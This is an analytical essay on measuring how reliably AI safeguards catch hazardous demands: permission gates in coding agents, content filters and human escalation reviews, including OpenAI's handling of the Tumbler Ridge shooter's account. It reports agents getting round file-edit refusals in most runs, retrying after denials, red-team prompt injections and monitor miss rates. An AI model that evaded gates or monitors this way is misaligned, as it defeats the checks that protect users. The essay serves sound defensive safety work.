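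What an agent is told about a refusal seems to strongly affect whether it tries to get round it. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and had an AI model continue each one until the agent needed to edit a file that the system would not let it change. Each of the three agent models tested took some step to get round the refusal in 87 to 94 of its 100 runs. When the project's instructions said not to edit read-only files or change their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, and Kimi K3 still did it in 13 runs. Many of the original workarounds therefore look like attempts to repair what the agent took for a fault. Auto mode and Auto-review tell the agent that a denial is deliberate, which should help, although Lim and Neo's agents were given the rule before the refusal.

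A simple model shows what clustering does to the figures. Let m be the gate's miss probability for each hazardous action, and r the chance that the agent makes another hazardous attempt after a denial. If every attempt is independent and nothing limits their number, the chance that one eventually gets through is

m + m(1 − m)r + m[(1 − m)r]² + … = m / (1 − (1 − m)r)

If the agent has to stop after three denials, only the first three terms count. With m = 0.17, which is Anthropic's March figure for real dangerous actions, the results are:

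| Chance of another attempt, r | Harm gets through, no limit | Harm gets through, stop after three denials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 39% |
| 1 | 100% | 43% |

A better classifier helps less when the agent is persistent. At r = 0.9 with no limit on denials, halving the miss probability lowers the chance of harm only from 67% to 48%, because the agent responds to the extra denials with extra attempts. With the limit in place, the chance falls from 39% to 21%. The limit therefore provides part of the protection, and an unattended Claude Code run that continues past the third denial is closer to the middle column.

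Attempts are unlikely to be fully independent. A classifier that blocks one attempt will probably block a similar one, which moves the results back towards 17%. But the agent may switch to an action that looks more innocent and is harder to catch. Neither company has published r or the miss probability for repeated attempts. The closest figure is OpenAI's report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

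In the model, the number of demands also depends on the gate. At r = 0.9 with no limit, the agent makes about four hazardous attempts for each harmful result it pursues. Halving the gate's miss probability raises this to nearly six. The same agent would therefore look more dangerous behind a stricter gate. Operators can avoid this by counting all attempts at one harmful result as a single episode and measuring the share of episodes in which any attempt succeeds.

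Gates need to check each attempt at an action separately. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes gates generated from a company's written policies, gives the example of an airline booking that a customer confirms but that fails because of a formatting error. The agent silently tries again, and the gate blocks the second attempt because the customer's confirmation covered only the first. *NOMOS* calls a retry "a distinct authorization event", since what the agent submits the second time may differ from what the customer approved.

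### Approval by a person

A human reviewer has a different kind of dependence, on how many requests they have already seen. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore also planted dangerous requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited by a research vendor, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early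 in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

Routine use of a blowout preventer's pipe ram improves safety by revealing faults, but a human reviewer appears to become more likely to miss a harmful request as the number of harmless ones they approve grows.

Adding a person behind auto mode would have helped very little in this study. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, which would have lowered the overall miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16. Multiplying the two miss probabilities, as in layer of protection analysis, would therefore overstate the protection.

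The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs. A developer guarding a live customer database may check actions much more closely, and in March Anthropic itself called auto mode arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts in the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of dangerous commands still get through.

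Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to such use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the tester study with evidence from real work, but it is weaker evidence about cause because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different tasks. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not give a miss probability or a rate of harm per hour.

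### Why the miss rates differ

Anthropic's March figure of 17% comes from 52 real actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In these actions, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outside destinations, auto mode missed 5.7%.

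The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the real actions and 1.8% of the synthetic ones. Most of the misses were therefore actions that the first stage flagged and the second stage cleared. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a later test by an AI safety company, which inserted attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against taking 7%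 as the miss rate on real traffic.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the highest miss rate. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions (confidence interval 74% to 87%). The 128 prompts asked for routine work on software infrastructure. Their purpose was always clear, but they left open exactly what the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable.

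Part of the reason is that 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Among the 160 actions that reached it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The formula for combining outages with wrong judgements, share missed = U + (1 − U)p, works here if U is the share of dangerous actions that skip the classifier and p is the share of the rest that it misses. With an overall share missed of 0.81 and p = 0.703, U is about 0.36. If the classifier had also checked the file edits and missed dangerous ones at the same 70.3% rate, the overall share missed would have fallen only to about 70%. Unlike an outage, this gap is part of the design, so it remains until someone changes the design.

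OpenAI reports Auto-review's recall, the share of hazardous demands it denies. The miss probability is one minus recall. Trębacz and colleagues measured recall of 90.3% on synthetic cases of agents exceeding their authority and 99.3% on synthetic prompt injections. The second figure covers only attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When they included destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%. They explain that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because the attacks weren't serious enough to deny. The gate's miss probability on prompt injections is therefore either 0.7% or 9.8%, depending on which attacks count as hazardous demands.

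A third figure, 96.1% on a benchmark called MonitoringBench, uses a larger unit, the whole sequence of actions. A sequence counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it. A reviewer with an independent 50% chance of missing each hazardous action would still catch 97% of sequences containing five such actions, though some harm might occur before the first rejection.

OpenAI's auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox, and 99.93% of all actions went ahead. These figures measure how rarely the gate interrupts work. A gate that approved everything would score 100% on both, so the rates don't show how often the gate catches harmful actions.

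| Gate | Hazardous demands in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real actions beyond the user's authority | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | 1,053 planted commands | 11% |
| Auto mode, improved | Apollo Research's attacks | 7% |
| Auto mode | Dangerous actions in ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic actions beyond the user's authority | 9.7% |
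| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% |

The demands in each row come from a different population. The gates do best when the danger is clear from the action itself, such as sending secrets to a stranger. They do worse when the same action could be right or wrong depending on what the user meant. Ji and colleagues chose tasks in which the user's meaning was unclear, and they describe their result as reflecting a fundamentally different workload rather than contradicting Anthropic's.

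The miss rate depends as much on the mix of hazardous demands as on the gate. If 90% of an operator's hazardous demands resembled Anthropic's synthetic data transfers and 10% resembled the ambiguous tasks, auto mode would miss about 13% of them. With an even split, it would miss about 43%. Auto mode also changed between March and August, so some of the differences in the table may come from newer versions.

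### Harm rates that include the agent

Some evaluations count how often harm occurs, which depends on the agent as well as the gate. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Without a gate, the average success rate was only 0.09% against the Claude models but 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

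The Claude models followed so few of the injected instructions that auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The zero success rate is good news for users, but it is weak evidence about the gate's miss probability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was about 70% lower with Auto-review, though some of that reduction may come from the sandbox. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

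Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported that an outside researcher had got past auto mode, and that in a few runs the gate had blocked the agent's attempts to clean up afterwards.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 682 coding tasks designed to tempt an agent into causing harm. With no gate, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm when the agent used the model GLM-5.3-Flash, and 52.7% when it used DeepSeek-V3.2. A company that changes its agent's model can therefore multiply the demand rate without changing the gate.

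Auto mode lowered the figure for GLM-5.3-Flash from 19.7% to 14.8%. On another 102 tasks, where the text of the command didn't reveal the harm, it lowered the figure from 71.6% to 62.7%. These results may not match the product as sold, because Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and used different agent software for the runs without a gate.

Their own gate, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox and examines what it changed. If the changes go beyond the user's request, Caper undoes them. It reduced harm to 6.7% on the first set of tasks and 7.8% on the second. On the second set, it blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless program. A gate that reads only text can't tell the harmful program from the harmless one, however strict it is. Most of the harms in these tests occur inside Codex's default sandbox, so Codex's reviewer would not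 have seen them.

### High-demand or continuous mode

Like a filter, an action gate acts on demand, because only dangerous actions require it to block anything. It does not belong in continuous mode, even though it checks one action after another for as long as the agent works.

The demands are frequent enough for high-demand mode, even for a single user. At the payroll software company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions include a denial. A developer who runs ten sessions a day would see about one denial a day. Even if only one in a hundred sessions with a denial involved a real hazard, that developer would have two or three hazardous sessions in a working year, and a company with a hundred such developers would have one every working day. A particular catastrophe, such as the loss of an entire database, may still be rare enough for low-demand mode.

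The best argument for continuous mode is that the agent may try again within seconds of a denial, which leaves no time to repair the gate. If every fault in the gate immediately exposed the user, the distinction between the two modes would hardly matter, as Marszal argues for machinery.

Auto mode avoids this for one important kind of fault. If the server that runs the check gives no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, so an outage stops work instead of letting unreviewed actions through. The Azure filter described earlier, by contrast, passes requests when it is down. Auto mode in effect tests for a verdict before every action it sends for review, so high-demand mode is the better fit. This doesn't protect against wrong verdicts, or against configuration mistakes that keep an action from reaching the gate.

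A gate also relies on inaction being safe. This is true for most coding work, because a command that doesn't run leaves the files unchanged. But an agent that balances a power grid or tries to stop malicious software may cause harm by doing nothing. A gate that wrongly blocks such an agent can create the hazard by itself, which is characteristic of a continuous function.

### Longer unattended runs

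Agents now work alone for much longer. In February 2026, Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reported that top users let the agent run for more than forty minutes at a time. By July, Apollo Research was writing about tasks that last hours or days. Codex sessions stop for human approval about 1/200 as often with Auto-review as with manual approval.

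This raises the rate of harm even if the gate stays equally good:

harmful events per calendar hour = share of time the agent runs × hazardous demands per running hour × miss probability

Suppose an agent proposes one hazardous action for every ten hours it runs. The table uses miss rates from the tester study and invented running times.

| | Person approves | Auto mode, short runs | Auto mode, long runs |
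|---|---|---|---|
| Running time per day | 1 hour | 1 hour | 20 hours |
| Share of hazardous demands missed | 86% | 11% | 11% |
| Harmful events per calendar hour | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Average time between harmful events | 12 days | 91 days | 4.5 days |

Auto mode misses about an eighth as many hazardous demands as the testers did. If it lets the agent run about eight times as long, harm per calendar hour is no lower than with a person approving. But the agent does far more work in that time, so harm per finished task may still be much lower. Miss probability is the right figure for choosing between two gates, but a company deciding whether to leave agents running overnight needs the hourly rate.

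The chance of a harmful event also depends on the length of the run. At 0.011 harmful events per running hour, if the events are independent, a 40-minute run has a 0.7% chance of at least one, and a 24-hour run has a 23% chance. If the events cluster, fewer runs will have any, but a run that has one may have several before anyone looks at it.

The calculation assumes that the miss probability doesn't change during a run. The tester study supports this, since auto mode blocked about the same share of planted commands however long the session had lasted. But those commands were clearly dangerous regardless of what the user had said earlier. Auto mode also enforces limits that users state in conversation, such as an instruction not to publish code yet, by rereading the conversation at each check. In a long session, Claude Code may condense the conversation and lose the message that set the limit.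 Anthropic therefore advises users who need a guarantee to set a fixed rule, which applies however long the agent runs.

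## Escalation reviews that are rarely triggered

Filters and action gates handle constant traffic, so operators are more likely to notice when one stops working. An escalation review may go months without a case, and an empty queue looks the same whether there was nothing to escalate or the alerts have stopped arriving. Even a working review that averages one case a quarter has about a 14% chance of receiving none for six months.

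An escalation review that is rarely triggered can stop working without anyone noticing. Smoke alarms have the same problem, which is why they have a test button. Staff can test a review with a drill, a form of proof test in which they send a made-up case through the process and check whether it produces the right response. Low-demand mode and PFDavg (the average probability of failure on demand) suit a review well as long as drills can be run more often than real hazardous demands occur.

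### Four parts that can break unnoticed

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible threats of violence. When automated systems flag an account or conversation, trained staff review it in context and may dismiss the flag, ban the account or escalate the case. Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the risk. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police.

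An escalation review needs a trigger, a queue, a reviewer and someone with the authority to act. The faults in this table are invented examples.

| Part | Task | A fault that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Flags the case | An update changes a threshold, and the alarm no longer fires |
| Queue | Holds the case until someone opens it | Alerts go to the mailbox of an employee who has left |
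| Reviewer | Judges how serious it is | The only person trained for such cases has changed jobs |
| Authority to act | Suspends the account or calls the police | The manager on the night rota no longer has the right to approve a referral |

The review needs all four parts to work, so their fault rates add up. If each part breaks silently once in eight years, the review breaks about once in two years.

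These are all standing faults. A reviewer who reads a dangerous case and wrongly closes it has made a misjudgement instead.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system detected the first account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the usage rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required for a referral to the police. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees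 had debated alerting the authorities.

Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the victims' families allege OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and the company's global affairs team overruled them. OpenAI denies that the head of that team took part in the decision not to tell the police, or that public relations influenced it.

In both versions of events, the trigger worked for the first account, but the later failure occurred at a different point in each. If OpenAI is right, its reviewers applied a referral rule that was too strict. O'Leary writes that the company has since loosened the rule, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would refer the same account today. Under IEC 61508, such a mistake in the specification would be a systematic failure. If the families are right,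 the reviewers judged the case correctly, but the people with authority to act did not follow their advice.

The second failure was that nothing triggered a review. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who come back missed a second account the attacker had opened, and the company found it only after her name became public. More careful reviewers could not have helped, because the account never reached them. One miss doesn't show whether the detection system was broken or had misjudged the account.

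The public record may stay incomplete for some time. OpenAI is challenging in court an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In November it asked a US judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the shooting, and its lawyers are trying to keep the attacker's messages to ChatGPT sealed (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Nobody can say whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. Outsiders also can't use the case to estimate the probability that the review misses a dangerous account, because they don't know how many such accounts the reviewers handled correctly.

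### How often to drill

Suppose a review breaks silently once in two years on average, so λ is 0.5 a year. With yearly drills, the usual approximation λτ/2 gives an average unavailability of 25%. That is slightly too high because λτ isn't small here. Averaging the exact probability 1 − e^(−λt) over the interval between drills gives

U = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ)

which is 21% for yearly drills and 6% for quarterly ones. This assumes that each drill finds any fault and that staff repair it at once.

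The reviewer's own misses add to U. If the reviewer wrongly closes 20% of the dangerous cases that arrive, the total share missed is U + (1 − U) × 0.2, as for a classifier with outages. The last column assumes one real case every five years.

| Drills | Review out of service | Dangerous cases missed | Average time between missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 21% | 37% | 13 years |
| Quarterly | 6% | 25% | 20 years |
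| Monthly | 2% | 22% | 23 years |

Going from yearly to quarterly drills helps a lot. Most of the remaining misses are misjudgements, so the company would gain more from better training or a second opinion than from another eight drills a year.

With quarterly drills, PFDavg is 6% if it covers only time out of service, which is within the SIL 1 band. Including the misjudgements raises it to 25%, a risk reduction factor of four, which is too low for any SIL. Process plants have safeguards this weak too, and Wood notes in *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* that engineers have very little guidance on how to handle them. A review that stops three in four dangerous cases may still be well worth having, but a company shouldn't use SILs to describe it.

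### Comparing drills with demands

Drills protect people only if they find a fault before a real case does. The bracket in the joining formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−δτ))/(δτ), gives the chance that a real case comes first, where δ is now the number of real cases a year and τ is the time between drills in years. This chance depends only on δτ, the number of real cases per drill. A hypothetical review with one real case and one drill a year is in low-demand mode under IEC 61508, and 37% of its faults are exposed by a real case before a drill. Another review with two real cases a year and monthly drills is in high-demand mode, but the figure is only 8%. The standard's once-a-year threshold therefore puts the better-protected review in the mode where proof tests are supposed to matter less.

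The proof-test condition that the IEC dropped in 2010, which allowed at most two demands per test, would be a better guide, though engineers disagree on how strict it should be. exida's *Mode (Low Demand)* gives the process industry's version as less than one demand every two test intervals, which is four times as strict. With quarterly drills, the IEC's ratio on its own would allow up to eight real cases a year, and exida's fewer than two. At the IEC's limit, a real case would come before the next drill after 57% of breaks, compared with 21% at exida's limit. The stricter ratio seems better for a review, because people may die in the case that reveals the fault.

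Some reviews get too many cases for drills to outnumber them. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is over two a day, so meeting exida's ratio would take more than four drills a day. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Both channels are in high-demand mode, and if either broke down completely, the unexpected lack of referrals or reports would reveal it within days.

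A referral count is a poor estimate of the demand rate. It leaves out dangerous cases that the review missed, includes any unfounded referrals, and rises if a company loosens its criteria, as OpenAI has. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no figures for earlier quarters and didn't say how many conversations the referrals came from.

The same staff may also handle both common and rare cases. A hypothetical team might deal with threats of violence every day and with a suspected biological weapon once in five years. The daily cases show that the queue works and that people are reading it, but not that the weapons alarm still fires or that anyone on duty knows who is authorized to act on it. The rare case should therefore be classed as low-demand, and the company still needs to run drills for it.

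### What a drill cannot reveal

The figures of 21% and 6% assume perfect drills. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) defines a partial proof test as one that detects some failures and leaves others hidden. Some dangerous faults are revealed only by a real demand, and *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) models these as a separate group with its own failure rate.

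Faults that drills miss can account for most of the review's average unavailability. Suppose drills reveal four in five of the ways the review can break, and only a full audit every five years finds the rest. Average unavailability with quarterly drills is then about 25% instead of 6%. Monthly drills would lower it only to about 23%, because they would still miss the remaining fifth.

A drill doesn't test the steps before it starts or after it stops. If staff put the made-up case directly into the queue, they skip the trigger. They usually have to skip the last step too, because they shouldn't report an invented gunman to police who don't know about the drill. HSE lists similar obstacles in chemical plants, where engineers can't test some components in the usual way while the process is running. A company could test part of the last step by arranging a practice call with the police. OpenAI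 has promised Canada a direct point of contact, which would make that easier.

Backups can also hide faults. HSE lists redundant channels (duplicate equipment for the same task) as one place where a test may not reveal every failure. If either of two managers can approve a referral, a drill can succeed even if one of them has been unreachable for a year.

Drills are also a poor test of reviewers' judgement. The danger is usually clear in a made-up case, while real users may be joking, writing fiction or only hinting at what they intend. Reviewers who recognise a drill may also take more care than usual. A company can estimate reviewers' miss probability better by mixing realistic cases into ordinary work without warning, but it still decides the correct answer to each drill. On OpenAI's account of Tumbler Ridge, reviewers would have passed a drill copied from the June 2025 conversations by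 making no referral, because the rules called for none. Someone from outside would have had to question the rule to find that fault. However, staff might well have found a weakness in the detection of returning users by banning a test user and then opening a second account in the same way.

### A review behind a filter

Companies often rely on a review to catch what a filter misses. The filter may face a demand every hour and the review only every few years, so the two can need different measures of reliability. *High/Continuous Demand Hazardous Scenarios in LOPA* (2016) examines whether layer of protection analysis still works with this mix of demand rates and presents a way to keep using it.

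Lundteigen and colleagues suggest treating each failure of the high-demand layer as a starting event for the next one:

hazard rate = PFH of the first layer × failure probability of the second layer

In their flare system, the trip may fail to respond 0.01 times a year. If the mechanical element behind it fails one time in 100, harmful events occur 10⁻⁴ times a year, which is their tolerable limit.

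For a classifier, the first factor should be the number of hazardous demands it misses per unit of time. Suppose a filter faces 40 hazardous demands a year and misses 5%, or two a year. If a review behind it misses 20% of those, harm gets through 0.4 times a year, and the two layers together miss 1% of hazardous demands. Using the filter's PFH instead could badly understate the harm, because one outage counts as a single failure but may send dozens of cases to the review.

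The multiplication also requires the review to learn about the cases that the filter missed. The mechanical element in the flare system does this because it responds to the gas pressure directly, without a signal from the trip. Many escalation reviews would have no such trigger of their own, because they start only when the filter raises an alarm. Then both layers have to work before the review can do anything, and the share of cases in which it fails to act is

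1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.24

or 24%, not 1%.

How much this matters depends on the harm. If the danger lies in the model's answer, and the filter blocks every answer it flags, 5% of harmful answers get through with or without the review. If the danger is an attack that the user could carry out without the answer, only the review can prevent it, and the review fails to act in 24% of cases. The Tumbler Ridge case was of the second kind, because banning the account didn't restrain its user.

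A company can trigger reviews independently of the filter by taking reports from other users or by searching old conversations for patterns that the filter doesn't look for. Anthropic later searched its contractors' messages this way and found conversations that the disabled filter had never logged.

Even if the trigger is separate from the filter, a single cause can make both fail at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For example, two classifiers built on the same model may have learned the same blind spots from the same data.

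Even partial overlap removes much of the benefit. Let the filter miss 5% of dangerous cases and the review's own detector miss 10%. If their errors were independent, 0.5% would escape both. But if half of the filter's misses use a disguise that always fools the detector too, the share is

0.05 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.0275

or 2.75%, more than five times as much. People don't fully solve the problem, as the testers behind auto mode showed by refusing so few of the commands it had missed. A detector that works from different evidence, such as how an account behaves over several weeks, has a better chance of catching what a text classifier overlooks. Reviewers and filters may also share a written policy. If it doesn't count vague threats as dangerous, both will pass them however different their methods are.

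### When cases arrive in waves

A review can be in low-demand mode for years and then move to high-demand mode within a day. Jahanian describes the same possibility for equipment that limits the damage after a hazardous event, such as a fire. This equipment can't be in continuous mode because it responds only after an event, but frequent fires would put it in high-demand mode. A newly shared jailbreak or a widely reported attack that others try to copy might have the same effect on a review.

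Suppose a review is drilled quarterly and is unavailable 6% of the time, and a wave of ten dangerous users appears in one week. The product formula gives an average of 0.6 cases missed because the review is down, the same as for ten cases spread over fifty years. If the cases were spread out, the review would almost never miss all ten. In the wave, there is about a 6% chance that the review is already broken when the first user appears, and it may then miss every one of them. The next drill will probably come too late, so the outcome depends on how quickly someone notices the fault and repairs it. A drill at the first sign of a wave would help more than the next scheduled one.

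False alarms don't change the mode because they aren't hazardous demands, but reviewers have to open each one to find that out. Many false alarms at once therefore put the review under the same strain as high-demand mode. Suppose a team can handle 20 cases a day and normally gets five. A faulty update to the trigger then produces 60 a day for five days, leaving 200 cases waiting. If staff take them in order, a dangerous case that arrives then will wait ten days, and the backlog will take about two weeks to clear. Anyone who acts within a week of the alarm will do so before a reviewer has read the case, even though nothing in the review has broken and it would have passed a drill in an ordinary week. An attacker could cause the same delay on purpose by setting off alarms from many accounts.

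Staff can shorten the wait for urgent cases by sorting the queue, and OpenAI's reviewers can already give low priority to cases that seem low-risk. But sorting is another judgement that can be wrong. If it puts one in ten dangerous cases at the back of a long queue, and those cases are read too late, a team that normally misses 20% of dangerous cases will miss 28% until the backlog clears.

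## What logged data can show under each measure

To quote any of these figures, a company has to calculate it from its own records, and each measure requires different data. For a miss probability, the company needs the number of hazardous demands that reached the safeguard and the number the safeguard missed. For a rate per hour, it needs the number of harmful events and the hours over which they occurred. The company can calculate the hourly rate without counting demands, but the result holds only for the demand rate during those hours.

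### One month read three ways

An invented filter has the following log for one month.

| Entry | Count |
|---|---|
| Hours in service | 720 |
| Requests screened | 10,000,000 |
| Requests blocked | 5,000 |
| Blocked requests that were truly hazardous (4%) | 200 |
| Known leaks (hazardous requests that got through) | 3 |

The same three leaks give three very different failure rates.

| Reading | Calculation | Result | Place in the SIL tables |
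|---|---|---|---|
| Per request | 3 / 10,000,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | Better than SIL 4 (PFDavg column) |
| Per hazardous demand | 3 / 203 | 1.5% | SIL 1 (PFDavg column) |
| Per hour | 3 / 720 | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | About 400 times too high for SIL 1 (PFH column) |

The per-request figure depends mostly on how many harmless requests people send. If harmless traffic doubles and the same three leaks occur, the figure halves.

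As with action gates, the miss probability is useful for comparing two filters, but comparison with a tolerable rate of harm requires the hourly miss rate. The hourly rate is the miss probability multiplied by the demand rate. Here, 203 hazardous demands in 720 hours is 0.28 an hour, and 1.5% of that is 4.2 × 10⁻³ misses an hour. If hazardous demands double next month and the mix stays the same, the miss probability will still be 1.5%, but the hourly rate will double.

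The SIL labels are only a rough guide. Under IEC 61508, 203 hazardous demands a month would put the filter in high-demand mode, so the PFH column would apply. The 1.5% is also a miss probability rather than a PFDavg, and this log can't be used to calculate a PFDavg because it doesn't record outages.

Three leaks are also very few. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 4.3% for the miss probability and from about 9 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻² for the hourly rate. Both intervals assume that the company knows about every leak.

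### Leaks that nobody has found

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) requires perfect failure detection for drawing statistical conclusions from operating records. A filter can hardly meet this requirement, because a user who gets a harmful answer has little reason to report it.

Undiscovered leaks would change the three readings as follows.

| Actual leaks | Per request | Per hazardous demand | Per hour |
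|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5% | 4.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 30 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13% | 4.2 × 10⁻² |
| 200 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 50% | 0.28 |

With 200 leaks, the filter misses half of hazardous demands, yet the per-request figure is still in the SIL 4 band. The per-hazardous-demand figure rises a little more slowly than the other two because each extra leak also adds a hazardous demand to the total.

The direct way to look for unknown leaks is to read a random sample of the traffic that the filter allowed. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes such an audit of a mental health chatbot, in which clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000 without seeing what the automatic systems had decided. They judged whether each conversation contained signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and whether the chatbot had offered crisis resources. The audit gives an upper limit on the failure rate through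 the "rule of three". If a random sample of n items contains no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 0.5% for 600 conversations.

That limit applies to all conversations, most of which may have involved no risk. It allows up to 100 misses across 20,000 conversations. If 400 of those conversations involved a risk of self-harm, 100 misses would be a quarter of those cases. The audit also leaves out any cases that the clinicians failed to recognise.

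For the invented filter, random audits are even less informative because hazardous requests are so rare. If reviewers read 10,000 allowed requests and find no leaks, there could still be up to 3,000 leaks in the month. To lower that maximum to 30, they would have to read a million requests and still find none. Reviewers should find more leaks for the same effort if a second classifier picks out the most suspicious 1% of requests for them to read. But the company would still need a random sample of the other 99% to estimate the maximum number of leaks there.

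The company could also measure what share of leaks it finds. Staff could use test accounts to send requests that they know will get past the filter, then count how many the usual monitoring detects. If monitoring detects one in ten, finding three real leaks suggests there were about 30 in total. The true number could be higher, since leaks that staff know how to produce are probably easier to find than the rest.

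An operator that keeps all its traffic can draw a random sample from it, which most people who test classifiers cannot do. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that failure rates from test images are unreliable, however many images there are, because nobody drew them at random from everything the classifier will see. They allow an exception where some process generates all the cases, such as every X-ray a hospital takes in a year. The operator's position is similar, but its sample represents only its own past traffic, just as the X-rays represent only that hospital.

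### Blocks that may have prevented nothing

The count of 200 hazardous blocks is also uncertain, because reviewers would probably read only some of the 5,000 blocked requests. If they read 500 and found 20 hazardous ones, the estimate would be 4%, with a 95% interval from about 2.6% to 6.1%. Over that interval, the number of hazardous requests blocked would range from 130 to 305, and the filter's miss probability, counting only the three known leaks, would range from 2.3% down to 1.0%.

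Some of those blocks may not have been needed. Many AI models refuse harmful requests by themselves, and a request the model would have refused is not a hazardous demand, because letting it through would do no harm. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compares several monitors, each set to flag 1% of a collection of ordinary requests. On one set of test requests, five monitors were 1.1 to 3.2 times as likely to catch a request the model refused as one it answered. When the monitors were instead set to flag 1% of a second, harder collection of ordinary requests, these ratios rose to between 1.2 and 11.3.

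A log of blocks can make a filter look better than it is, because the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. If a filter blocks 200 requests and leaks three hazardous ones, its miss probability appears to be 1.5% (3 of 203). But if the model would have refused 150 of the blocked requests, only 50 of the blocks prevented harm, and the miss probability is 5.7% (3 of 53). The company can check by running the blocked requests through the model offline, with the filter off.

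Engineers who assess self-driving cars have the same difficulty. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a car's planned movement. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, it is unclear whether braking was necessary. An analyst has to simulate what would have happened without the braking, using data recorded before the monitor stepped in, and the result depends on the simulation. For an action gate, the company could run the blocked command in a disposable copy of the system. An escalation review has no equivalent, because the company can't test what a suspended user would have done if the account had stayed open.

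### What to record about each decision

For each decision, Salako and Muhammad would ideally log the classifier's version and settings, the input needed to judge the decision later, and tags for the operating conditions. The tags let an analyst assess one set of conditions at a time, such as city driving on a dry day. For a filter, useful tags would include the type of harm, the language and how the request reached the model.

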